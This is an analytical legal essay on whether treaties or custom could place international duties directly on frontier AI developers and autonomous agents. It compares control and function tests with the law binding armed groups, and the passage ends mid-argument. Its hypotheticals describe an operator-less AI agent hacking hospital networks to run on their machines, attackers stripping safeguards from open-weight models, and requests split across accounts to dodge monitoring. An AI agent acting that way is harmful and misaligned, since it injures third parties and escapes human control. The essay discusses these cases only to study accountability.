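# Direct International Obligations for AI Developers and Autonomous Agents: Control Tests and Function Tests

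## Direct duties, indirect duties and three test cases

International law is the rules that states make for their dealings with one another. It covers war, trade, the sea, the treatment of foreigners and, since the mid-twentieth century, how a state treats its own people. Nearly all of its duties fall on states, but a few fall on non-state actors: armed groups in civil wars, organizations such as the United Nations, individuals who commit war crimes and, in one or two narrow areas, companies.

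Lawyers often use one of two tests to explain why one of these outsiders has a duty. Under a control-based test, the duty depends on what the entity controls, which may be its own members, territory and the people on it, or someone else's conduct. Under a function-based test, it depends on the task the entity performs or the purpose for which states created it. Both tests are much older than AI. A small number of companies, known as frontier AI developers, now train models at or near the highest existing level of general capability. Some of those models run as autonomous agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act on other systems without a person approving each step. Could control or function justify putting international duties directly on the companies, or even on the agents?

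### Where the rules come from

Most international duties come from treaties, which are written agreements between states, or from customary international law, which is unwritten and arises from general state practice accepted as law. Some, such as the ban on torture, exist in both.

Treaties and custom both depend on state consent, though custom does so more loosely. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates no obligation for a state that has not agreed to it. A state can stay outside a customary rule if it objects persistently while the rule is forming. Matos (2026) points out in *The Imposition of International Obligations on Domestic Non-State Actors* that companies and private individuals have no comparable say. They cannot ratify a treaty or escape a customary rule by objecting to it, and on the orthodox view their behavior does not help to form custom.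 Lawyers have rival theories of how international rules can bind companies and individuals without their consent.

The usual starting point is a 1928 case about the pay claims of railway officials in Danzig. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that a treaty cannot, as such, "create direct rights and obligations for private individuals", but that states may intend to adopt rules that do. A treaty therefore binds only states unless those states intended otherwise.

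### Direct and indirect duties

A great deal of international law concerns private conduct without binding any private party. To sort the two situations, Markos Karavias proposed three conditions in a 2013 book on companies, and Matos extends them to non-state actors in general. An entity has a direct obligation only if:

1. a rule of international law (a treaty, custom or a general principle of law) applies to the entity's own conduct, without a domestic statute in between;
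2. a breach makes the entity itself responsible under international law, so that it owes, for example, reparation;
3. implementation rests on international law, so that any court hearing the case can apply the international rule itself.

An indirect obligation is a duty on a state to regulate private conduct. The private party has only the duties that the state's domestic law creates.

Suppose a cloud company in state A rents servers to a customer who uses them to run an AI system that breaks into hospital networks in state B. States have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable care to keep activities on their territory from seriously harming other states. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that this duty arguably extends to AI agents that states allow people to develop and deploy on their territory. If it does, state A has to act. It might pass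 a law that makes cloud companies identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend dangerous accounts, all measures that *From Compute to Coercion* discusses. A company that ignores such a law answers to A's regulators. If A never passes one, B has a complaint against A, but the cloud company has broken no international rule. *From Compute to Coercion* expressly does not claim that private providers themselves bear a general due-diligence obligation.

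Now suppose a treaty required cloud companies to suspend any customer they know to be attacking hospitals, and to make reparation to the injured state if they fail to do so. A company that failed to suspend such a customer would be in breach of international law whatever A's statutes required or allowed, and B could complain about the company directly.

The company can have such a duty before any court exists to apply the rule, because the third condition requires only that a court could apply it. The UN Security Council set up the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 with power to try crimes committed since 1991. Vázquez (2005), in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, reasons that trying people for the earlier crimes would have violated the principle against retroactive punishment if the rules had not already bound individuals when they committed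 the crimes.

A treaty's wording can suggest that it binds private parties directly when it binds only states. The 1929 Warsaw Convention on air travel provides that a carrier "shall be liable" for certain injuries to passengers, and the US Supreme Court has described it as imposing liability on airlines. Vázquez thinks this description is imprecise. In his view, the convention obliges states to have their courts apply its liability rules, and the airline's own duty comes from whatever domestic law gives the treaty effect. The UN convention on racial discrimination is easier to classify. It covers discrimination by "any persons, group or organization" but requires states to end it, so a company that discriminates does not violate the convention. A plain statement that the rule applies directly to private parties, or a provision that subjects them to international enforcement, would settle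 a doubtful case.

The main AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), follows the indirect model. It was opened for signature in Vilnius. Under Article 3, "Each Party shall address risks and impacts" from the private use and development of AI, and each party declares how it will do so. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 and declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors through its own AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Ukraine, on signing, declared only that it would take "other appropriate measures". If both the EU and Ukraine become bound, a developer that sells in both places will face different duties under the same convention. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed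 the published drafts and counts the drafters' decision to regulate private actors only indirectly among the changes that lowered the treaty's level of protection.

The distinction matters in practice to company managers, who must pursue shareholders' interests within the law. Vázquez observes that if international duties are only indirect, "the law" means the domestic law of the places where the company operates. A direct duty would bind the company everywhere, including in states that never passed a law imposing it.

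States have even more at stake. Under an indirect duty, a government decides how strictly to implement the rule and can quietly fall short, but a direct duty takes that decision away. Vázquez argues that if an effective mechanism enforces direct duties, states will lose control over compliance and resist, but that without one, companies will widely ignore the duties and international law will look weaker. Ryngaert (2016), reviewing Karavias's *Corporate Obligations under International Law*, also doubts that direct duties would do much for the victims of corporate abuse, and would rather rely on states and markets, which already have ways of enforcing rules.

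The argument for direct duties is that states sometimes cannot or will not regulate. The classic worry is that a poor country will relax its rules to attract a multinational richer than itself. This applies less well to frontier AI, because the industry's chokepoints are concentrated in a few firms in a few jurisdictions, as Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect*. The governments there are strong enough to regulate, as US export controls on advanced chips show, but they may be unwilling. If a developer's home state prefers not to restrain it, people harmed elsewhere have only an indirect claim, which their own government must press against a more powerful one. That is the strongest practical reason for wanting a direct duty on AI developers, but it is also a reason to expect the home state to refuse to create one.

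No general international duty binds AI developers directly. For now, their duties come from domestic law and voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 and parts of the EU AI Act require frontier developers to publish their risk frameworks, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, Chesterman notes, states made commitments of their own but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights.

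### Why legal personality does not settle the matter

One shortcut to the conclusion that customary international law binds companies relies on international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law. States have this capacity in full. The argument is that companies have at least some of it, because investment treaties let them bring claims against governments before international tribunals, and that custom must therefore bind them, as international legal persons, much as it binds states.

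Matos explains that the argument is circular. International personality is a label for the finding that some rule gives an entity a right or a duty, so it cannot be the ground for a further duty that no rule contains. An investment treaty that lets a company sue a government shows only that the company can hold that particular right. In the arbitration *Urbaser v Argentina*, Argentina counterclaimed that a foreign investor had an international duty to supply the population with drinking water and sanitation, and the tribunal rejected the counterclaim. Matos connects the result to the principle that a duty on states, even on all states, does not automatically become a duty on companies.

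This circularity also means that lack of legal personality is no defense. Armed groups typically have no legal standing in the country where they fight, and its government regards them as criminals. Yet Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions places duties on each party to a civil war, including rebels. Whatever personality these groups have comes from that rule, which states wrote. Vázquez agrees that the concept of international law does not prevent states from placing duties on private parties by agreement.

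This matters most for AI agents. The useful questions about their international duties are whether any rule has agents as its addressees (the entities it is meant to bind) and whether an agent could do what the rule requires. Debate often starts instead with whether an agent is, or should be, a legal person. That is the wrong place to start for international duties, because legal personality would only describe an agent for which both answers were yes.

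### Two uses of a test

Control and function each enter legal argument in two ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Sometimes the test is a threshold in an existing rule. Additional Protocol II to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on civil wars, binds armed groups only if they control enough territory to carry out sustained and concerted military operations. Common Article 3 may still bind groups that fall short. A function test can also serve as a threshold. The articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, deal with people who exercise governmental authority because the official authorities have collapsed or disappeared. If the circumstances call for someone to exercise that authority, the articles treat what those people do as an act of the state. This is attribution, the treatment of one actor's conduct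 as the legal act of another. It makes the state responsible, but the people who stepped in acquire no international duty of their own under that rule. The legal effect of passing a threshold test therefore depends on the rule it belongs to.

In other arguments the test is a reason for making a new rule. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states scale the duties of cloud companies based partly on how much control each company has over the infrastructure and how much leverage it has over the customer. No existing international rule makes a cloud company liable on those grounds, so the paper is giving governments a reason to legislate. States have occasionally acted on this kind of reason at the international level. Companies that explore the deep seabed do so under contracts with the International Seabed Authority, and Karavias counts these contracts among the rare sources of direct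 corporate duties. In Ryngaert's summary, states found it functionally necessary to bring such companies under international law.

Protocol II binds rebel groups that control territory because states adopted a rule about civil wars and chose territorial control as the condition for applying it. A frontier developer has a somewhat similar kind of control, since it decides who may use its model and on what terms, much as a rebel group decides who may pass through its territory. That likeness might be a good argument for a new treaty, but anyone who makes the argument has to show that the likeness goes deep enough and that the treaty would work. It does not show that international law already binds the developer. Matos would go further and presume, unless the evidence shows otherwise, that states did not mean a given rule to bind non-state actors.

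Protocol II does not apply to a developer, because a developer controls no territory. States may still have good reason to give developers duties of another kind.

### Three test cases

"AI developers" is too broad a label for judging either test, because what a developer controls depends heavily on how it releases its model. Suppose an AI model does most of the hacking in the earlier example of the attack on state B's hospitals.

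A hosted developer runs the model on servers it controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The company can see which account sent a request and what the model did with it. It can refuse requests, close the attacker's account, change the model's behavior for everyone, or withdraw the model altogether. According to Social Cyber, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers in June 2026 because US export controls required it to restrict them to US nationals and it had no means of sorting customers by nationality. The company could cut off every customer within days but could not single out those the rule targeted. Monitoring also has gaps, since an attacker can split a job across several accounts so that each request looks harmless. If someone steals a copy of the model, the developer has no control over that copy.

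The open-weight developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Before publication, the developer has as much control as the hosted developer: it chooses the training data, builds in safeguards, tests for dangerous abilities and decides whether to publish at all. Afterward it has almost none. It cannot see the attack on the hospitals or recall the copy the attackers are using, and they may well have retrained that copy to remove its safeguards. A license can forbid such uses but cannot physically prevent them. Any control-based duty on this developer would have to apply to what it does before release, because it could not comply with one that applied afterward. One company can be a hosted developer for one model and an open-weight developer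 for another.

The agent without an operator keeps running after the person or company that deployed it is gone. For example, a small firm might set up an agent to buy and resell server capacity, give it login credentials and access to an account with money in it, and then dissolve. The agent keeps paying for its own servers and breaks into hospital networks to use their machines. Just Security describes existing agents that can use outside software and write and run their own code, but the missing operator is hypothetical. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that agents like this lack legal personhood but are de facto subjects of law because their actions will either comply with the law or violate it. That describes their behavior but leaves open who would make reparation to the hospitals.

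The difficulty of this case depends on where the agent's model runs. If the agent sends its requests to a model hosted by the developer, that company can cut it off, and the case becomes a version of the first one. The harder version is an agent running its own copy of an open-weight model on rented servers. Its developer cannot reach it, and its operator no longer exists. Only the company renting out the servers can still shut it down, and that company may mistake the agent for an ordinary paying customer.

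## How an entity can be bound without its consent

International law has placed duties on rebels and war criminals for decades without their consent, and lawyers still disagree about why those duties hold. The disagreement matters for both tests because, on some explanations, an entity acquires duties by controlling territory or doing a government's work, while on others, control and function are only reasons states might have for choosing to bind it.

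The usual explanation for why international law binds states is that they consent to it. In its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, the International Court of Justice treated the agreement of the affected states as the only way international rules could have arisen. Consent does not fully explain why every state is bound, since a newly independent state must follow existing customary law. Matos notes that such a state can at least help change custom afterward, while an armed group or a company formally cannot. International organizations are more like states in this respect, because a treaty creates obligations for them only if they agree to it.

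Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions binds armed groups without their consent. It applies to a civil war in the territory of one of the "High Contracting Parties", meaning the states that joined the conventions, but its duties fall on "each Party to the conflict". In 1949 the negotiators rejected an amendment that would have placed those duties on "High Contracting Parties" instead. According to the standard commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016), the duties apply automatically, whether or not the armed group has accepted the article and whether or not the other side obeys it. Individuals are in a similar position. The Nuremberg tribunal reasoned that men, not "abstract entities", commit international crimes, and it did not ask whether the defendants had agreed to the rules.

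Kleffner (2011) observes in *The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups* that different explanations of why the law binds an armed group lead to different sets of rules, and that a humanitarian worker who cannot tell a commander why the law applies will have trouble persuading anyone to follow it. In the 1960s, Vietnam's National Liberation Front asserted that treaties others had joined did not bind it.

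### Five explanations

The leading explanation is legislative jurisdiction, which Sandesh Sivakumaran set out in a 2006 article. A government can make law for everyone under its authority. Ratifying a treaty is one way to use that power, so the treaty's rules bind everyone in the country, including rebels fighting that government. The Soviet delegate to the conference that drafted Additional Protocol II likewise held that whatever a government signs binds everyone within its territory. The theory's great advantage is parity, since rebels are bound by every humanitarian rule the state has accepted, whether or not they hold territory or ever win. Murray (2015), in *How International Humanitarian Law Treaties Bind Non-State Armed Groups*, accepts the theory and suggests using it to give non-state actors treaty duties in other fields, such as human rights.

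Antonio Cassese objected that the theory produces only domestic duties, because the state binds the rebels through its own law. Kleffner answers persuasively that states already accept international duties on behalf of individuals, as when they agree to make an act an international crime, and can do the same with humanitarian law. Whether the state's authority rests on nationality or territory is a harder question. Nationality cannot explain why Protocol II binds a foreign fighter whose own state never joined it. If the authority rests on territory, a group's duties would change whenever it crosses a border, and Matos finds no support for that.

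Matos's more serious objection is that Sivakumaran's short statement of the theory conflates a state's imposing duties on its people with its consenting for them, by ratifying "on behalf of all individuals within its territory". If states did consent for their people in this way, every treaty would bind every person and company in the country, and a software firm would have duties under the state's extradition treaties. Defenders avoid this result by saying that a treaty binds private parties only if the states that made it intended that. But then the states' intention explains why private parties are bound, and the supposed consent adds nothing to the explanation.

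An armed group must also be bound as an organization, because its fighters cannot meet some obligations individually. Common Article 3 forbids punishment without a fair trial, and Protocol II requires education for children, but only an organization can set up a court or a school system. Matos, however, doubts that a state can legislate for a group whose existence it refuses to recognize. This difficulty largely disappears for companies, because domestic law creates them.

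A second explanation relies on international legal personality, and it is as circular for armed groups as it is for companies. In 2005, a UN commission of inquiry on Darfur reasoned that insurgents who pass a certain threshold of "organization, stability and effective control of territory" are international legal persons, and that customary rules on civil wars therefore bind them. This reasoning includes a control test without a reason why control should create duties. The explanation also covers only custom and general principles. Where treaty law goes further, as Kleffner thinks it does on recording the position of landmines, the stricter rule would bind the government but not the rebels.

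In 1981, Cassese based rebels' obligations under Protocol II on their consent. He applied the scheme in Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty can create an obligation for an outside state only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Armed groups often accept humanitarian rules, and by 2011, 41 of them had signed "Deeds of Commitment" on landmines and child soldiers, which the organization Geneva Call collects. Kleffner thinks such a commitment makes it harder for a group to reject the rule later, which is a strength of the consent approach. But under this approach a group that refused to sign would have no treaty duties, although Common Article 3 binds it regardless. The analogy with states is also weak, because the consent requirement protects what the International Law Commission called the "independence and equality of States",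 and rebels have no such equality.

Two further accounts begin with what the group does or wants. On the de facto government account, a group that governs part of a country takes on the state's international obligations along with the state's work. On the succession account, it takes them on because it claims to be the country's rightful government. The ICRC's older commentaries, which Jean Pictet edited, combined the two accounts. On their reading, an authority that exercises "effective sovereignty" has the state's duties because it claims to represent the country. The law of state responsibility gives the succession account some support, since it treats the earlier conduct of rebels who win as that of the state they now run. Kleffner adds that a group hoping to govern usually cares how other governments see it, so an appeal to its future role may persuade it.

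The de facto government and succession accounts both leave out too many groups. De facto government requires fairly stable control and working institutions. Few of today's rebel movements have these, but Common Article 3 also binds the movements that don't. Succession cannot explain the duties of a group that wants to keep a region lawless and profit from it. It also has trouble with a group that tried to take power and lost, because that group had duties during the war, before anyone knew the outcome.

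### States as the only lawmakers

Matos's own account, published in January 2026, is based on states' power to make international law rather than on consent. States can impose duties directly on people, companies and armed groups. This power does not depend on nationality or territory, so a state can help make a rule that binds someone who has never had any connection to it. Private actors have no vote, though they may lobby and states may be wise to consult them. Matos defends this on the ground that international rules affect third parties, so whoever makes them needs a way to weigh competing interests. States have mechanisms for this, but companies do not, and their directors may even have a legal duty to favor one interest.

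A rule binds private actors only if states addressed it to them, and Matos would presume that states did not do so.

The presumption draws on the Danzig railway case. After the First World War, Danzig became a Free City under the League of Nations, while Poland ran most of its railways. A 1921 agreement between Danzig and Poland governed railway staff who moved into Polish service, and some of them later sued the Polish railway administration for money in Danzig's courts. In April 1927, the League's High Commissioner decided that they could sue on their employment contracts but could not rely on the agreement. Danzig appealed to the League's Council, which asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for an advisory opinion, *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928). The Court said that an agreement between states does not by itself create rights or duties for individuals, but it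 looked for a contrary intention and found one in the agreement's terms, in a passage that *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig Case (the Beamtenabkommen)* reproduces.

Kate Parlett reads the opinion as requiring a clear intention to create individual rights, and Matos applies the same requirement to duties. This is an extension, since the case was about money that the officials said the railway owed them. It seems fair, because an unexpected duty harms a person more than an unexpected right does.

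Common Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions easily overcomes the presumption, because the words "each Party to the conflict" show that it addresses the parties themselves. Those words may also cover companies. *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (Fortin, 2026) reports that the ICRC's updated 2025 commentary confirms that a private company can be a party to a civil war if it meets the same criteria as other organized groups. An AI developer that fielded its own forces might therefore have duties under the article, but selling software to one side would not obviously be enough.

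Matos names two main limits on the power. First, states cannot use it to violate peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that states cannot set aside by agreement. For example, a treaty could not validly require a developer to supply a model for selecting genocide victims. Second, states must respect each other's sovereignty and authority to regulate. For the second limit, Matos cites the Permanent Court's 1927 *Lotus* judgment, under which a state may not, without permission, "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

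The second limit substantially restricts the power that the theory gives states. They need no link with a company to bind it, but every company is in some state's territory, and if that state objects, the states imposing the duty may have infringed its sovereignty. Territory can therefore be a ground for objection, though it is not the source of the duty. A skeptic might also object that Matos infers the power to bind from the duties that this power is supposed to explain. Matos can reply that somebody must have created those duties and that states are the only lawmakers available. This explains less than the five older accounts aimed to, but unlike any of them it covers war criminals, rebels and companies.

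### The Security Council and Kosovo

The UN Security Council's practice is somewhat hard to reconcile with this account, because the Council regularly makes demands on non-state actors. In 2014, its Resolution 2178 demanded that foreign terrorist fighters "disarm and cease all terrorist acts and participation in armed conflict". Michael Wood and Eran Sthoeger, in a study of the Council, found that it has long addressed non-state actors in terms that purport to bind them. Yet Articles 25 and 48 of the UN Charter, which make the Council's resolutions binding, apply only to states.

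Matos bases the Security Council's power to bind private actors on Article 24 of the UN Charter, in which member states agree that the Council "acts on their behalf". On this view, a resolution expresses the will of states as a whole, and since states can bind private actors, so can the Council, even if a particular member opposed the resolution. This reads a lot into the phrase. The members agreed that the Council should act for them in keeping the peace, but it is a further step to say that they also let it legislate for individuals, a power that appears nowhere in the Charter.

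The International Court of Justice came close to the question in 2010. UN Security Council Resolution 1244 had placed Kosovo under UN administration after the 1999 war. Kosovo's leaders declared independence in 2008, and the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the declaration was lawful. *Accordance with International Law of the Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010) considers whether those who issued the declaration had violated the resolution and concludes that they had not. The Court saw no indication that the Council had meant to place on them "a specific obligation to act or a prohibition from acting".

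The Court asked whom the Council had meant to bind, as Matos would. It would have had little reason to ask this if a resolution could never bind private people. Matos claims only that the Court appeared to accept, or at least did not dissent from, the possibility that a resolution could bind them. This caution is justified, because the Court never explained how a resolution could bind people who are not UN members.

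The opinion also gives function a small role. Before turning to the resolution, the Court considered in what capacity the authors had acted and concluded that they were representatives of Kosovo's people, acting outside the provisional institutions under the UN administration. If they had acted as those institutions, the legal limits on the institutions' powers would have applied. The capacity in which people act can therefore help decide whether a rule addresses them, even if it does not create the rule.

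### What is left for the tests to do

If Matos is right, an international duty can bind an entity that passes neither a control test nor a function test. A treaty could bind the largest AI developers by listing their names. The tests would still help those drafting the treaty. States would want it to cover companies founded later, so they would probably describe a class, such as any company that can withdraw its model from use. That class would include a developer that hosts its model, but not an open-weight developer that has already published its model. The description would have legal effect only because states had put it in the treaty, and they could have chosen annual revenue instead. Matos offers policy advice on when states should use this power, but a duty would be just as binding if they ignored it.

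On the de facto government account, a group takes on a state's duties by governing, and no rule has to name groups of its kind. The best evidence for this comes from human rights law, where the treaties formally bind only states. According to Armed Groups and International Law's *The legal regime protecting persons living in territory* (2020), states acting through the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council have nonetheless called on armed groups with de facto control of territory to comply with human rights law. Whether that law binds the groups is still controversial. The Geneva Academy's *How the UN Human Rights Council Addresses Armed Non-State Actors* quotes a former adviser, Annyssa Bellal, who thinks UN practice strongly suggests it does when a group exercises governmental functions or controls territory and a population. In its 2016 commentary, the ICRC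 considered the general question unsettled, but said it seemed accepted that groups with territorial control and government-like functions "thereby" incur human rights responsibilities.

The word "thereby" suggests that the control and the functions produce the responsibility, as the de facto government account holds. Matos could reply that states used the UN resolutions to make demands of particular groups, which fits the view that states decide whom to bind. The dispute depends on whether the resolutions create a duty or recognize an existing one, and a phrase like "call on" is compatible with either, or with no legal duty.

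People who live under a rebel administration need protection from whoever runs the police. On the de facto government account, they have it even if no drafter foresaw their situation, while on Matos's account they must wait for states to act. For AI, the same gap in protection could last a long time, because the home state of a powerful developer may not want to fill it.

Even so, the de facto government account does little to explain how current AI developers could be bound. It applies to entities that govern, and a company does not run courts or police over the millions of people who accept its terms of service. It is also unclear whose obligations the company would inherit. A rebel administration takes over the duties of the state whose territory it holds, but a developer with customers in a hundred countries has displaced none of their governments.

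### A treaty made by twenty states

Suppose twenty states conclude a treaty that names a company offering its AI model as a hosted service. The treaty requires the company to report any serious cyberattack carried out with the model and to suspend the accounts used. The company's headquarters, staff and servers are all in another state, which refused to join. Does the treaty bind the company?

On most of the older accounts, the treaty does not bind the company. None of the twenty states has legislative jurisdiction over the company unless the company has, say, a subsidiary in one of them, and Matos notes that the theory is unclear about companies with a presence in several states. Legal personality would bind the company only to custom and general principles, and neither includes this duty. The company does not govern anyone or hope to, and its home state has no obligation under the treaty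 that the company could take over. On Cassese's account, the treaty plainly shows an intention to bind the company, so only the company's written acceptance is missing. The twenty states might obtain that acceptance by making it a condition of access to their markets.

On Matos's account the treaty passes most of the tests. The twenty states have overcome the presumption by naming the company, a duty to report cyberattacks conflicts with no peremptory norm, and the states need no connection with the company. But Matos says that states in this position would be vulnerable to a claim that they had infringed the home state's sovereignty, especially if the new duty conflicts with domestic law. Suppose the home state's export controls forbid the company to give foreign governments technical details about its models, and the treaty requires those details in each report. The company cannot obey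 both, and it will almost certainly obey its home state, whose police can come to its offices.

It is unclear whether the duty exists in the meantime. Matos calls sovereignty a limit on the power to impose duties, which suggests that the twenty states have failed to create one. But the consequence Matos describes is a claim against the twenty, which is compatible with a valid duty on the company and a grievance for its home state. The *Lotus* judgment offers the twenty some help. After a French and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas, Turkey prosecuted the French officer, and the Court found no violation. It prohibited states from exercising power on another state's territory but left them considerable freedom to apply their laws to people and events abroad. On that reading, the twenty may write the rule but may not send inspectors to the company's offices without the home state's permission.

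The twenty states could also lower the risk by narrowing the duty. If it covered only attacks on computers in their territory, or only customers there, the home state would have a weaker complaint. The duty would look much like ordinary market regulation, which each of the twenty could impose through its own law.

This compromise does not work for an open-weight developer. The duty would have to cover testing and the decision to release, which both happen in the home state, and the company cannot publish a model's parameters everywhere except in twenty countries. A treaty that governed the release would therefore govern what the company does at home, and the conflict over sovereignty would be hard to avoid.

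If the agent without an operator runs on servers in one of the twenty states, the state with the strongest claim to regulate it has already agreed. But Matos's theory is about people, companies and organized groups of people, and it gives no reason to think that states can impose a duty on software.

Even a valid duty on the hosted developer would need a court to enforce it, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states. Matos also thinks that duties like this one are not owed to any particular state and work more like criminal prohibitions, so the treaty would have to say who may bring a claim. The twenty states could have their own courts hear claims, and enforce judgments against the company's bank accounts and property in their territory. If the company has no assets there, they would depend on its home state to enforce the judgments.

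A Security Council resolution would avoid the argument about sovereignty because, on Matos's reading of Article 24, the home state's opposition would have no legal effect. But the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, are permanent members of the Council, and either could veto it.

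## Organisation and the ability to comply

Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions places duties on each party to a civil war but does not define a party. Rioters and street gangs also use violence, but the Conventions are not generally thought to bind them.

Under the older law described in Clapham's *Human rights obligations of non-state actors in conflict situations* (2006), rebels acquired international rights and duties only when states recognized them as insurgents or belligerents. Recognition raised the rebels' standing, and states have hardly used it since the First World War. Today international humanitarian law applies once the fighting reaches certain thresholds, even if the government insists that it faces only criminals. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) likewise treats the existence of an armed conflict as a matter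 of fact that requires no declaration or recognition.

### When a group becomes a party

The modern test for armed conflict within a single state comes from the prosecution of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Tadić argued that there had been no armed conflict where the alleged crimes took place, only a political takeover. The appeals judges rejected this in 1995. They held that such a conflict exists when there is "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organised armed groups", or between such groups. Later judges interpreted this as requiring that the violence be intense enough and the group organised enough.

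The fullest account of both is the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* (2008), which concerned crimes against ethnic Albanians in the Macedonian village of Ljuboten in August 2001, when the government was fighting an Albanian rebel force called the National Liberation Army (NLA). To assess intensity, the judges considered how far the clashes had spread, what weapons each side used, how many people had fled and whether the UN Security Council had taken an interest. They thought the fighting was intense enough, even though the highest estimate of deaths that year was only 168. At least 64,000 people had left the country, another 70,000 had been displaced within it, and the government had called up its reserves and sent in tanks and combat helicopters.

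On organization, they sorted the evidence that earlier trials had used into five groups:

- a command structure, such as a headquarters, ranks and a high command that authorizes operations;
- the ability to carry out organized operations, for example by coordinating units or holding territory;
- logistics, including recruits, training, weapons, uniforms and radios;
- discipline and the ability to implement Common Article 3, which may show in disciplinary rules, training and regulations that actually reach the fighters;
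- the ability to speak with one voice, for example by negotiating a ceasefire.

No single item on the list is essential, and the NLA did poorly on several. It had perhaps 2,500 fighters in June 2001 and carried some of its supplies over the mountains on donkeys and mules. Its written regulations told brigade commanders to observe the laws of war, but the judges had no direct evidence that these regulations were in use throughout the force. In January and February it had consisted mostly of small local bands, but by August it had a recognized leader and several working brigades, and it could make ceasefires and keep an agreement with NATO to disarm. The judges concluded that by then it was a party to an armed conflict.

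The defense argued that the NLA's crimes proved its leaders could not control their fighters. The judges accepted that frequent violations can be a sign of poor discipline. However, leaders sometimes order crimes, and a planned campaign of terror requires considerable organization. The test is whether the group has "the organisational ability to comply", so a group that could obey the rules but chooses not to is still a party.

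Additional Protocol II has a higher threshold because it demands more of a group, such as caring for the wounded and detaining prisoners decently. The group must control territory, have a responsible command and be able to implement the Protocol. According to the ICRC's commentary, meeting these obligations takes "some degree of stability in the control of even a modest area of land". Many rebel groups do not meet this threshold. When states drafted the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 1998, they refused to make the Protocol's threshold a general condition for war crimes in civil wars, partly because it would have excluded conflicts in which the parties held no territory.

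### A rule can bind only a body able to follow it

One threshold is higher than the other, but the same idea explains both. A rule addressed to a group is pointless unless the group can follow it, so the more a rule demands, the more organization the group needs. The ICTY judges required a group's leaders to have at least enough control over its members to implement the basic obligations of Common Article 3. They cited a Belgian military court that refused to apply the article to Somalia in 1993 because the groups fighting there were anarchic and had no responsible command. Negotiators sometimes use the same reasoning. Clapham notes that a 1990 human rights agreement between El Salvador's government and the rebel FMLN described the FMLN as having "the capacity and the will" to respect human rights.

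No treaty states this as a general principle, and not everyone accepts it even for Common Article 3. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law argues that the article sets no specific requirement of organization, and that states deliberately left one out so that arguments about a group's structure would not delay protection for civilians and prisoners. It adds that the tribunal's criteria come mainly from trials of individuals and should not become extra conditions for applying humanitarian law. Fortin reports that the ICRC's 2025 commentary similarly warns against relying too heavily on criminal judgments to interpret the article.

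This is a fair objection to a long checklist, since a government could use one to argue that its opponents never qualify. It is weaker against a minimum requirement of organisation, because a crowd could not hold the fair trials that Common Article 3 requires. The Guide itself accepts that a rebel group's duties vary with its organisation and territory. For instance, the rules on detention depend on what the group controls.

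A group does not always need a hierarchy to be able to comply. *Decentralized armed groups* argues that a group without a central command can sometimes be a party to an armed conflict if other evidence of organisation makes up for it. This seems right if the test is meant to show whether the group can keep its members within the rules, since a loose network with strong shared rules might do that better than an army whose members don't obey their officers.

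Under this principle, the ability to comply is necessary for a body to have an obligation, but not sufficient. A village choir can refrain from taking hostages, but Common Article 3 does not apply to it.

### The Kenya decision

International criminal law has its own test for organizations, which serves a different purpose. Under the ICC's statute, murder and similar acts are crimes against humanity only when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that furthers "a State or organizational policy". After Kenya's election in December 2007, groups linked to the rival parties attacked people they presumed, mostly from their ethnicity, to support the other side. The ICC's prosecutor asked for permission to investigate, and the judges had to decide what kind of organization could have such a policy.

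Two of the three judges took a broad view in the ICC's 2010 decision. They rejected some scholars' argument that only state-like organizations count, reasoning that the drafters would not have added the word "organizational" if they had wanted to exclude non-state groups. They held that the test should be a group's "capability to perform acts which infringe on basic human values", rather than its formal nature or level of organization. They listed six factors that might help to decide this, including command, control of territory, the means to carry out a large attack, and whether crime against civilians was a primary purpose of the group, but said that a group need not meet them all.

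Hansen (2011) describes the capability criterion as a new threshold. The third judge, Hans-Peter Kaul, rejected the criterion. He thought that an organisation need not be a state but should share some of a state's characteristics, such as leaders who make policy and the power to impose it on members. Otherwise, he feared, the ICC would take over cases that belong in national courts. In a later dissent in the same situation, ICC (2011), Kaul repeated that judges must draw a line "between international crimes and ordinary crimes" and would have left the Kenyan cases to Kenya's authorities.

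Under Common Article 3, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a group's leaders could make its members obey the rules, while the Kenya majority asked whether the group could do great harm. A violent but chaotic militia might therefore pass the Kenya test and fail the tribunal's.

The legal results also differ. A group that becomes a party to a conflict has duties of its own, but a group that counts as an organization in the Kenya sense acquires none, because the ICC tries only individuals. The group's existence merely helps to make those individuals' acts crimes against humanity.

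### From armed groups to AI developers

Since Common Article 3 binds groups that never consented to it, someone might try to extend its logic to frontier developers as follows:

1. Common Article 3 binds a group whose leaders can make its members follow basic rules.
2. It binds the group because of that ability.
3. A frontier developer's managers can make the company follow basic rules.
4. So international law binds the developer too, or at least ought to.

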